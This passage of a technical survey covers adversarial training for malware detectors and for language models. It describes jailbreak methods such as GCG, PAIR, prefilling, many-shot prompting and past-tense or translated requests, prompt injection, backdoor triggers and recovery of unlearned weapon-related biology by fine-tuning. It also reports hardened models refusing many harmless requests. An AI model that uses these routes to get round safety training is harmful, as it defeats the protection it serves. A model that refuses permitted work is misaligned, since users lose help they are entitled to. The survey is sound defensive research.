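One real attack hides an app's permission requests by renaming the tags that declare them. DREBIN caught 42% of the altered malware before hardening, 53% after feature-space hardening and 88% after hardening on the attack itself. Feature-space hardening cut the neural network's detection from 61% to 50%. It did not help MaMaDroid either. Two attacks that move code around inside the app got every file past MaMaDroid, both before and after feature-space hardening. Hardening on the attacks themselves raised detection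 to 77% and 96%.

MaMaDroid's failure looks like another case of poor coverage. Moving code shifts probability among many features at once, but the feature-space search changed single features in steps of 0.01. These small, separate changes are unlikely to add up to the same pattern.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of hardening on real attacks, because the renaming trick changes every app in the same way and a detector can learn it from a few dozen examples. When Berger and colleagues tested detectors on attacks they had not been trained on, the advantage shrank or disappeared. They hardened one copy of DREBIN on DroidChameleon, which encrypts text in an app's code. Its detection rate rose by 21 percentage points against an attack that disguises suspicious function names and by 9 against the renaming trick, but did not rise against a randomized version of that trick. The copy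 hardened in feature space gained 15, 11 and 12 points against the same three attacks. Hardening on the randomized trick generalized better, with gains of 29 points against the disguised function names and 11 against DroidChameleon.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that hardening a detector against a feature-space attack did not reliably protect it against a real one, or vice versa. Their detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a network first trained on photographs. It is retrained every month to keep up with new malware. The feature-space attack could change every pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range. The real attack, MalGuise, reroutes some of a program's function calls through new code at the end of the file.

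Hardening on the pixel attack didn't consistently protect detectors against MalGuise, and the pixel attack still defeated detectors hardened on MalGuise every time. The changes allowed in the pixel attack again probably didn't include all of MalGuise's, because rewriting a byte can change a pixel by much more than 8/255. Hardening also had little room to help, since MalGuise got only 13% of the malware past the unhardened detector.

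The size of the allowed changes mattered even when training and testing used the same kind of attack. A detector hardened on pixel changes of up to 2/255 missed about 2% to 5% of the malware under changes of that size, but 70% when the changes grew to 8/255. A detector trained with the same method at 8/255 missed 9%.

Hardening with the wider ball reduced ordinary detection by 10 to 16 percentage points, compared with at most 8 for the narrow one. Hardening on real examples could also reduce detection. The loss was at most 4 points when the examples were MalGuise versions of only the newest malware. When Li and colleagues also included modified versions of older malware, detection fell by 32 to 44 points, and each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of 15 minutes. Adding them lowered MalGuise's success rate only from 5% to 3%.

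### Feasible edits without real files

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to harden a detector on realistic changes without building a program for each one. The detector is part of a commercial antivirus product and reads a sandbox's report of the files, registry keys, commands and library functions that a program used when it ran.

They first worked out which changes to a report an attacker could cause by modifying the program. An attacker can add entries of any kind and rename most of them, but can't rename library functions or remove anything without the source code. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, then looks for sequences of these edits that make the detector accept a malicious report. If the agent renames a file, the software changes the name everywhere else in the report, so the report still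 describes a program that could run. The detector retrains on the successful reports, a new agent attacks it, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

A full run took about 45 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that building and running a modified program at every step would have taken seven years. They did check that the edits were possible on a few real programs.

The final test used a new agent that could make up to 1,000 edits to each report. It got 73.8% of the malware past the original detector, 72.2% past the one hardened with gradients, and none past the one hardened on feasible edits. With 2,000 edits, the figures were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%. All three detectors kept an ordinary accuracy of about 99%. The new agent used the same list of edits as in training, so the result doesn't cover an attacker with other methods. A better agent might also find evasions that this one missed.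 The malware came from only three families, which may have made it easier to recognize.

Even when an attack is limited to realistic edits, how it searches among them matters. *REPLICANT* compares two attacks on Android detectors that draw on the same collection of code fragments from harmless apps. The first greedily picks fragments by how much they lower the malware score, as in the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The second learns a strategy by reinforcement learning. When the second attack is used for hardening, the detector trains on every evasive app found during learning, including early ones from when the strategy was still changing.

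Hardening on the learned attack brought the success rates of both attacks below 17%, while hardening on the greedy attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the learned one. Both attacks could produce exactly the same apps, so the difference must come from which attack the defender used in training. The protection also weakened when attackers obtained fragments that the defender had not used. Ordinary retraining on newer malware weakened it further, unless the defender also attacked the new malware and trained on the results.

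### Coverage explains more than realism

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they move in the same direction as realistic ones, about equally far and through the same features. Their measurements distinguish malware from the other two tasks but don't explain why protection was better for botnets than for text. For movie reviews, protection was only partial even though the two attacks had a similarity of 0.89 and moved almost equally far. Protection was complete for the Neris botnet, where the similarity was 0.88 and FENCE, the realistic attack, moved about four times as far as the unrealistic one.

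The realism of the training examples doesn't explain the results either. Training on botnet examples that all broke the rules of network traffic protected the detector fully. Training on the MoEvA2 malware examples didn't help, even though they all obeyed the rules that Dyrmishi and colleagues had written down. Detectors trained on EvadeML's examples, which were working PDFs, failed against MalGAN.

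The best explanation is that hardening stops a real attack when the training search has already covered the weaknesses that the attack exploits. This is possible when the search space contains the real attacks, as the shared budget ensured in the botnet experiment. Containing them isn't sufficient, because much of the search can go to changes that no attacker could make, such as deleting the exploit from a PDF. In the text experiment, TextFooler's examples were more widely scattered in the network's last layer than the typos were, about twice as widely for offensive tweets, so the typos left much of TextFooler's region uncovered. The features must also allow a correct answer, which they didn't for some of the reverse mimicry files.

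After an experiment, it is easy to blame any failure on poor coverage, but this explanation does make a prediction about the malware experiment. If the feature-space attack moved examples as far as AIMED does, without changing the features that malware needs, hardening on it should begin to protect against AIMED. Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of examples, which does not test this prediction. They also report that projected gradient descent moved examples no farther once its limit reached 0.1, so a proper test would need a search that makes use of a larger limit. The test should also measure detection at a low false positive rate because, judging by the PDF detectors, covering so much more of the feature space would probably reduce detection there first.

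## Adversarial training on the embeddings and activations of language models

Training a language model against real jailbreak prompts requires searching for new ones throughout training, because each update to the model may block the old ones. R2D2, an early method of this kind, uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that one R2D2 training example needs 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients. An attack on the token embeddings needs 10 of each. On one GPU, a single update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

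Training on perturbed embeddings or activations is faster than training on adversarial prompts but less realistic, so developers have to hope that a model that resists the perturbations also resists the prompts. Experiments since 2024 show that these models resist some kinds of adversarial prompts much better than others, and that they often refuse harmless requests.

### One training step

The training data are triples of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. As before, f is the part of the network before the perturbation and g is the part after it. If f is only the embedding layer, the perturbation changes the token embeddings. If f includes the first eight layers, the perturbation changes the activations at layer 8. Let L(δ, y) be the negative log-probability that the perturbed network g(f(x) + δ) gives to the answer y, so a lower value means a more likely answer. The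 attack looks for

δ* = the δ within the budget ε that makes L(δ, ỹ) smallest

and training solves

min over θ of the average, over training triples, of [ L(δ*, y) − L(δ*, ỹ) ] + U(θ)

where U is a second loss that protects ordinary behavior. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the harmful request through f and record the vectors at the prompt's tokens.
2. Run about 10 to 16 steps of projected gradient descent on δ to make the harmful answer more likely.
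3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's weights so that, even with δ added, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Run some harmless requests without any perturbation, and adjust the weights to keep the answers good.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses each attack for four weight updates and trains for 500 steps. The subtracted term lets a model keep lowering its loss by making the harmful answer ever less likely, even as everything else it does gets worse, so Xhonneux and colleagues remove nearly all of a loss's effect on training once it passes a cutoff.

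Without U, a model could do well by refusing everything. The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary conversations with good answers. Another is to penalize changes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text, using the KL divergence to measure how far they have moved from those of the original model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that the KL penalty generally worked better.

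Developers choose the perturbation budget and the layer mostly by trial and error. Xhonneux and colleagues let each token's embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of budgets in every experiment. They found that perturbing several layers usually works better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget. Casper and colleagues preferred a single, fairly early layer, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. They acknowledged that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and to choose in a principled way.

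### Perturbations without a target

Casper and colleagues' version has no harmful answer ỹ. The attack looks for whatever perturbation makes the correct output least likely.

Their clearest success was with images. They planted eight trojans in an image classifier, hardened it on clean data, and tested it on those trojans and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They trained many versions with each method and compared the best trade-offs between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Latent training improved robustness to the new attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, measured by the area under the trade-off curve. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature.

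Latent training's advantage nearly disappeared for text. On a classifier that flags descriptions of injuries, it beat embedding training by about 1%, both on attacks written by people and on trojans. On the chat model Llama-2-7B, it removed trojans better than embedding training with one dataset and worse with another. Every method tested had some settings that entrenched the trojans further. The experiments did not include jailbreaks.

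### Perturbations toward a named behavior

An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, and training on such attacks teaches the model little about refusing. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore aimed the attack at a particular harmful answer, as in the objective above. They combined this with embedding attacks and tested the resulting model on six kinds of prompt attack that they had not used in training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

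| Attack | Original model | Refusal training, no perturbations | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request in response to the target's replies. Prefilling supplies the first words of the answer, AutoPrompt is an older token search, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, but it made PAIR more successful, and adding the perturbations reversed this. The model lost little capability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Training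 took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2 on Llama-2.

It is harder to tell how much the latent attacks contributed. On Llama-2-7B, embedding attacks alone had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little room for improvement. The automated grader was also unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false positives. However, they got past the hardened Llama-3 model manually by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

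Their backdoor (or trojan) experiment is better evidence for training on unrealizable attacks, because the defender could not have written the real input. They took five models in which other researchers had hidden a trigger phrase that switches off the model's safety training. Without using the phrase, they trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent attacks. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with latent attacks. Training with latent attacks greatly improved all five models. Backdoors are the kind of failure that relaxed adversarial training was meant to catch, though here the defender knew roughly what harm to look for.

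They also added latent attacks to methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The knowledge was easy to restore. Training repeatedly on just two examples recovered an average of 75% of the lost test performance when the forgetting method did not include latent attacks, and 60% when it did.

### Perturbing only the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training against embedding attacks alone is enough to make a model robust. They applied this method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), to five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. CAT raised every model's average robustness and, by their count, took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. But PAIR still often worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT.

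A variant called CAPO needs no harmless conversations, because its loss compares the model's answers with the original model's. On Phi-3-mini, it blocked every attack in the main tests. Running CAPO on Gemma without perturbations didn't improve robustness, so the gain doesn't come just from training on more refusals. Replacing the ten attack steps with a single large one gave about the same robustness, with a slightly worse trade-off against usefulness.

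They also found that researchers had been measuring the side effects with standard exams such as MMLU, which don't use the chat format. A model can score well on these exams and still refuse most requests in conversation. R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training set were phrased as commands. It would answer a harmful request if the user asked politely.

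### What later tests found

*MixAT* (2025) proposed a new method and retested the earlier ones. It used 40 harmful requests and counted a request as a failure if any of seven approaches, including simply asking, drew a harmful answer. This measures security better than a separate success rate for each approach, since an attacker can try them all. The retest also included XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, many worded like dangerous ones.

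The table's GCG, PAIR and "any approach" columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The last column gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. "Latent" means targeted latent training with a KL penalty.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Any approach | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 85 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
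| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5 | 42.5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, latent | 45 | 85 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, paraphrases | 55 | 15 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 15 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 7.5 | 70 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, latent (released model) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, latent (retrained) | 17.5 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
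| Llama-3-8B, paraphrases | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 40.0 |

CAT did much worse in these results than in the original ones. At least one approach worked on 70% of the requests for Zephyr-7B and 82.5% for Llama-3-8B. CAT sharply reduced the success of GCG, but PAIR worked on Llama-3-8B as often as before the training. The two papers also differ on which method better resists PAIR on Zephyr-7B. Xhonneux and colleagues measured PAIR success rates of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, but the rates in the retest were 7.5% and 42.5%. Both used about 40 requests from the same benchmark, so the result must depend heavily on how the tester runs the attack.

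Latent training held up better in the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, but retraining with their public code did not reproduce its robustness. On Zephyr-7B, every attempt either left the model easy to attack or damaged it. The version in the table scored 50% on an easy science exam, down from 81%, and another version scored 32%.

Excess refusal was also worse than it first appeared. CAT's released Zephyr model answered 97.5% of the 40 harmless questions that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, but only 50.8% of XSTest. The 40 questions share the grammar of harmful requests but don't sound dangerous, so a model that refuses anything that sounds risky can still answer them.

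CAT can severely reduce answer quality even when exam scores barely change. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied CAT to six models and used another language model to judge their answers to ordinary requests against those of an older reference model. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%, but the share of answers judged better than the reference fell from 91% to 16%. The trade-off was milder on Qwen2.5-7B, where GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6% and the share of better answers from 91% to 77%.

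Attacks adapted to the hardened model succeed more often than fixed ones. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded 1% of the time after either targeted or untargeted latent training, while an adaptive attack succeeded 30% of the time after targeted training and 75% after untargeted training. Attackers may not need an adaptive attack, though. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few of the ways people phrase requests, and use a second language model to generate more varied prompts before perturbing the embeddings.

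### Adding paraphrases

*MixAT* starts some of its embedding attacks from a real jailbreak prompt instead of the plain request. For half of the training batches, a language model paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the attack then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request x, the perturbation set contains every x′ + δ with x′ in R(x) and δ within the budget. This set is made up of many small balls around different prompts, whereas CAT uses a single ball around the original request.

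The table above shows why the combination helps. CAT stops most of GCG's suffixes but is less effective against PAIR's rewrites, while training on paraphrases alone stops most of the rewrites but lets GCG succeed more than half the time. MixAT cut the rate at which at least one of seven attacks succeeded to 15% on Zephyr-7B and 25% on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the rates were 15% and 7.5%, compared with 92.5% and 82.5% for CAT. One of the seven attacks uses the same kind of paraphrases as the training, but the others, including PAIR and GCG, were not used in training.

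Perturbing the paraphrases seems to work better than training on paraphrases and perturbations separately, which left failure rates of 22.5% on Zephyr-7B and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B. With only 40 requests, though, the differences are three requests on Zephyr-7B and five on Llama-3-8B. Preparing the adversarial examples in advance against the original model had a larger effect. It roughly doubled the failure rates, probably because the examples stopped being hard as the model improved.

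Hardening Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11 in rented computing time, compared with $20 for CAT, $8 for latent training and $192 for R2D2. R2D2 cost about ten times as much as CAT, a far smaller gap than the number of passes suggests. Adding some GCG suffixes to MixAT's training data raised its cost to about $80 and halved the failure rate to 7.5%.

The paper says MixAT has the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but its own figures for excess refusal make this doubtful. Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT refused 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and the two Qwen models refused 60% and 53%. Before MixAT training, all three refused 2% or fewer. A company could hardly release a general assistant that refuses this often, although it might accept this in a system where a harmful answer would do serious damage.

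### Why training on vectors helps against prompts

Containment can't explain CAT's success against suffixes. CAT's perturbations keep one vector for each original token and move it by at most a tenth of the average embedding's length. A suffix adds tokens to the prompt, and a paraphrase replaces most of the original ones, so the perturbation set contains no suffix attacks and practically no paraphrases. Containment is conceivable for activations, since a perturbation deep in the network might reproduce a suffix's effect on the original tokens. But the budgets in the experiments were chosen without measuring how far real jailbreaks move the activations.

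Fu and Wang offer a theory in which training on embeddings makes a model less sensitive to its input in general. They study a simplified transformer that receives a prompt of N solved regression examples and has to predict the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes M of the examples themselves by up to ρ. Up to constant factors, they prove that the error under attack is at most

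(1 + M·ρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches the input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls smoothly as ε grows, with no jump at the point where the ball becomes large enough to contain the attack, so the argument doesn't depend on containment.

Their formula for the trained model also shows where the robustness comes from. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, an embedding that leaves them unchanged, and a long prompt, the model's prediction is the correct answer divided by 1 + ε². The prediction is therefore correct at ε = 0, half the correct answer at ε = 1, and a tenth of it at ε = 3. A larger ε reduces the effect of tampering with the examples, but also the effect of the useful information in them. This is a linear model trained on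 a simplified version of the loss, so it can only suggest what happens in a chat model. But Xhonneux and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments, where larger budgets made Gemma more robust and less useful.

Based on the bound, Fu and Wang tried to improve CAT by penalizing differences among the singular values. The share of better answers rose from 37% to 65% on Vicuna-7B, with slightly weaker robustness, but fell from 46% to 30% on Llama-3.1-8B.

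The direction of the perturbations matters, so general smoothing isn't the whole explanation. Casper and colleagues also trained models with random perturbations of the same size, which gave worse trade-offs than adversarial ones on images. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations worked about as well as targeted ones against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The training seems to make the model less sensitive mainly in the directions that lead from a request to a harmful answer. GCG probably pushes the model in similar directions, since it also uses gradients to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. A rewritten request may get the same information out of the model in a different way.

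This account also fits the excess refusals. They look like forced errors, since XSTest is full of harmless requests that sound like harmful ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG across hardened versions of Gemma, and suggested that embedding attacks could stand in for GCG. The p-value they report, 0.0075, is what a correlation this strong would give with only four models. All of them were versions of the same model trained by the same method, and the result does not show whether the correlation holds for rewritten prompts.

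If missing directions are the problem, a more varied attack should help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier latent attacks teach the model to resist only one kind of harmful response at a time, usually plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages. Their attack optimizes several perturbations at an early layer to have large, distinct effects at a later layer. They report more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterward.

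Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object to confining perturbations to a ball, since nothing guarantees that the ball includes the vectors that matter. In their method, the first third of the network's layers acts as the attacker. The middle layers learn to treat a malicious instruction like a harmless one, the early layers then learn new ways to represent the instruction so that the middle layers fail to do this, and the process repeats. The attack can produce any vectors the early layers can learn to compute, so the developer doesn't have to choose a radius.

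### Text attacks and released models

Training on vectors makes less sense when developers can train on text. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two as defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They added ten trainable vectors to each hidden instruction in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, and tested six versions that combined three vector positions with two numbers of attack steps. Training on fixed text attacks cut the attack success rate on a standard test from 98.1% to 1.8%, while the six versions with trainable vectors had rates between 2.2% and 7.0%. In the worst case, the model's score on a difficult multiple-choice exam fell from 46.5% to 25.9%.

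The loss of capability is a real drawback of these versions, but the security comparison is weak because it didn't include attacks that adapt to the model. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on text attacks found by search, it scored 2.3% on the standard test, also no better than training on fixed attacks. Yet they report that training on searched attacks made models considerably more robust to adaptive attacks. The versions with trainable vectors might have shown a similar benefit in such a test.

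Chen and colleagues hardened Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, using a new loss function and text attacks found by search. These attacks were effective enough that the shortcut of perturbing embeddings or activations looked unnecessary. An attacker with 800 tries per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier defense, and the model's ordinary abilities did not noticeably suffer. Chen and colleagues also released the attacks so that other developers can train on them without repeating the search. Saved attacks worked well in their tests, unlike those prepared in advance for MixAT.

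It is unclear whether any company uses latent or embedding attacks to train the models it sells. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes latent adversarial training as a more general way to make models robust, which shows interest in the method but not that the company uses it. The public models from these experiments are research releases. Sheshadri and colleagues describe theirs as a demonstration of one technique, not a product. The largest model in the experiments with perturbed embeddings or activations has 32 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how the drawbacks would change in the much larger models that companies sell.

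## What latent-space attacks show about vulnerability to prompts

Developers can test a finished model with perturbed embeddings or activations even if they never train on them. Nobody can try every prompt, so testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Attacks on the model's internal vectors might help by predicting which models are vulnerable to untried prompts, or by giving an upper bound on how badly any prompt can make a model behave. A test can do one without the other. For example, if some perturbation made every model answer every harmful request, no prompt could do worse, but the test wouldn't show which models are more vulnerable to prompts.

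### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The main evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues' *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight methods of unlearning (training intended to remove chosen knowledge) to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make it forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their 65 test models were eight snapshots from each method's training and one model released by another team. They measured each attack by how much it raised a model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the knowledge the model was supposed to have lost.

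Five of the eleven attacks worked through the input: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a search that favors likely-sounding text, and a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Only two of these were latent-space attacks, one perturbing the token embeddings and the other the activations at layer 5. The remaining four changed the weights. One deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least, and three fine-tuned the model, one on unrelated encyclopedia text and two on biology papers.

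The table gives the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%. For each method, the table shows the snapshot with the best balance between forgetting and general ability.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
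| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

RMU disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. ELM trains the model to answer as if it were ignorant, and circuit breakers push its activations on the forbidden topic in unrelated directions. TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning. TAR looks strong here, but the resulting model often couldn't write fluently.

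Across the 65 models, the gains from embedding and activation attacks correlated with the gains from the best input attack, as did the gains from deleting weights and from fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. So evaluators can learn something about how a model will respond to prompts by testing it with latent-space attacks.

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks, which change the model's weights, did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues base their claim of a conservative upper estimate on this result, and make no such claim for attacks that perturb embeddings or activations.

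A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. One step is far too little to teach a model a field, so relearning can't be the main reason that fine-tuning on biology papers recovers the missing material. The model probably still had that knowledge before fine-tuning.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Weight changes don't include prompts as a special case, so the figure of 64 out of 65 is only an observation about these attacks and these models, and a new attack could break the pattern. To check this, the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a private attack that most of the research team couldn't access, which made it the closest test to an unforeseen attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text still predicted where the private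 attack would succeed, but the latent-space attacks, on embeddings and activations, did worst on this test, with only weak correlations.

Even where the estimate holds, it can be very loose. The best input attack raised the circuit-breaker model's score by 2 points, and the best tampering attack raised it by 40. Prompts that nobody has found yet may account for part of that gap, but the data don't show how much. The models also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. The best input attack recovered more from RMU than from circuit breakers (8 points against 2), while the best tampering attack recovered less (31 against 40). A developer choosing between the two models for a hosted service might pick the wrong one by looking only at the tampering results.

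Che and colleagues measured how much tampering attacks add for someone who already runs input attacks. They fitted linear regressions to predict the worst result from any input attack, then checked the predictions on unlearning methods left out of the fit. When the regressions used four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average input attack instead of the worst one. Input attacks already predicted one another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97.

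Che and colleagues argue that this understates the benefit. The two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in similar ways, so each is easy to predict from the other, whereas a new attack might resemble neither. This is plausible, but the institute's attack was the closest to a new one, and the latent-space attacks predicted it poorly. The 65 models also provide much less information than 65 independent ones would, because snapshots from the same training run resemble each other. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and use their p-values only as a rough description.

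The table also compares RMU with and without latent adversarial training. The version with latent training retained more of the knowledge it was meant to forget before any attack. The best input attack then added 7 points, compared with 8 for plain RMU, and the best tampering attack added 32, compared with 31. So latent training gave no visible protection against either kind of attack. Sheshadri and colleagues had found a modest benefit when they tried to restore forgotten knowledge by retraining on two examples. One pair of snapshots can't settle whether latent training helps, especially since the two started from different scores.

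The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Che and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on nine released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and the five input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on every model except the one trained to comply.

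They also tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The success of tampering attacks correlated with Cascade's success but did not generally exceed it. This result matters more than the favorable counts for judging whether tampering gives an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks, because a strong text-only attack could do as much as tampering with the model.

All the models in both experiments were derived from one model with 8 billion parameters. Che and colleagues note that other models may behave differently.

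### Why unlimited perturbations succeed

If an attacker can use a wide enough range of vectors, every model fails and the test no longer distinguishes between models. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that such a range exists for the standard language model design.

A typical layer in such a model takes a vector x, rescales it to a standard size, runs the result through some function h, and adds the output back to x:

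g(x) = x + h(N(x))

Here N is the rescaling step. Since N(x) always has a bounded size and h is continuous, the added term can never be longer than some maximum M. Suppose an attacker wants the layer to output a particular vector y. The attacker needs an x for which

x = y − h(N(x))

The right-hand side lies within a distance M of y for every x, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the x the attacker needs.

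To check the argument with single numbers, suppose a layer adds a value between −1 and 1 to its input, and the attacker wants an output of 10. An input of 9 gives at most 10 and an input of 11 gives at least 10, so some input from 9 to 11 gives exactly 10.

If every layer can produce any output, a stack of layers can too. Every text therefore has some set of input embeddings that makes the final layer produce it, and safety training cannot change this. Jiang and Haghtalab found embeddings that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which its training data can't have included.

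The theorem covers only what the network outputs at the positions whose embeddings the attacker sets, not the text a chatbot generates afterward. It does not apply to prompts, because they can use only a fixed vocabulary of vectors. It also shows only that suitable embeddings exist, and finding them could still be hard.

### Counting the bits

Finding them turns out to be easy, even when the target is text that the model has yet to generate. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Stanislav Fort attacked models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attack added a perturbation of any size to the vectors of the first few tokens, and tried to make the model continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence it could dictate about half the time, t, followed a simple rule:

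t = κ·f·a/n

In this formula, a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and n is the number of prompts on which the same perturbation has to work. The constant κ depends on the model and is about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, so an attacker who fully controls one vector in that model can dictate about 128 tokens on a single prompt. If the attacker can change only a quarter of the vector's numbers and the same perturbation has to work on two prompts, that falls to about 16 tokens on each.

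Fort explains the strength of these attacks by counting the bits an attacker controls. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 gives the attacker control of about 16 bits. In Pythia-70M, the vector for that token consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, so an attacker who sets the vector directly controls about 500 times as many bits. If control over the output grows in proportion to control over the input, attacks on vectors should be about 500 times as strong as attacks on tokens.

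One perturbed vector could dictate 24 output tokens, while an attacker who replaced input tokens needed about 8 of them to dictate one, so the measured ratio was about 200. The token attack was more efficient per bit, using about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with 22 for the attack on vectors. On this account, attacks on vectors do better mainly because the attacker controls many more bits, and they needn't exploit any special weakness.

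The count is rough because Fort compared the two attacks on only one very small model, and the token attack chose its tokens one at a time, so it may have missed better combinations. The rule for κ is also approximate. Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1 use vectors of the same length, but one vector controls about 128 tokens in Pythia-1.4B and 43 in Phi-1. Still, a factor of 200 leaves a lot of room for error, and it suggests that an embedding attack with no limits will beat almost any model, whether or not a prompt could.

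### Forcing an answer the model does not hold

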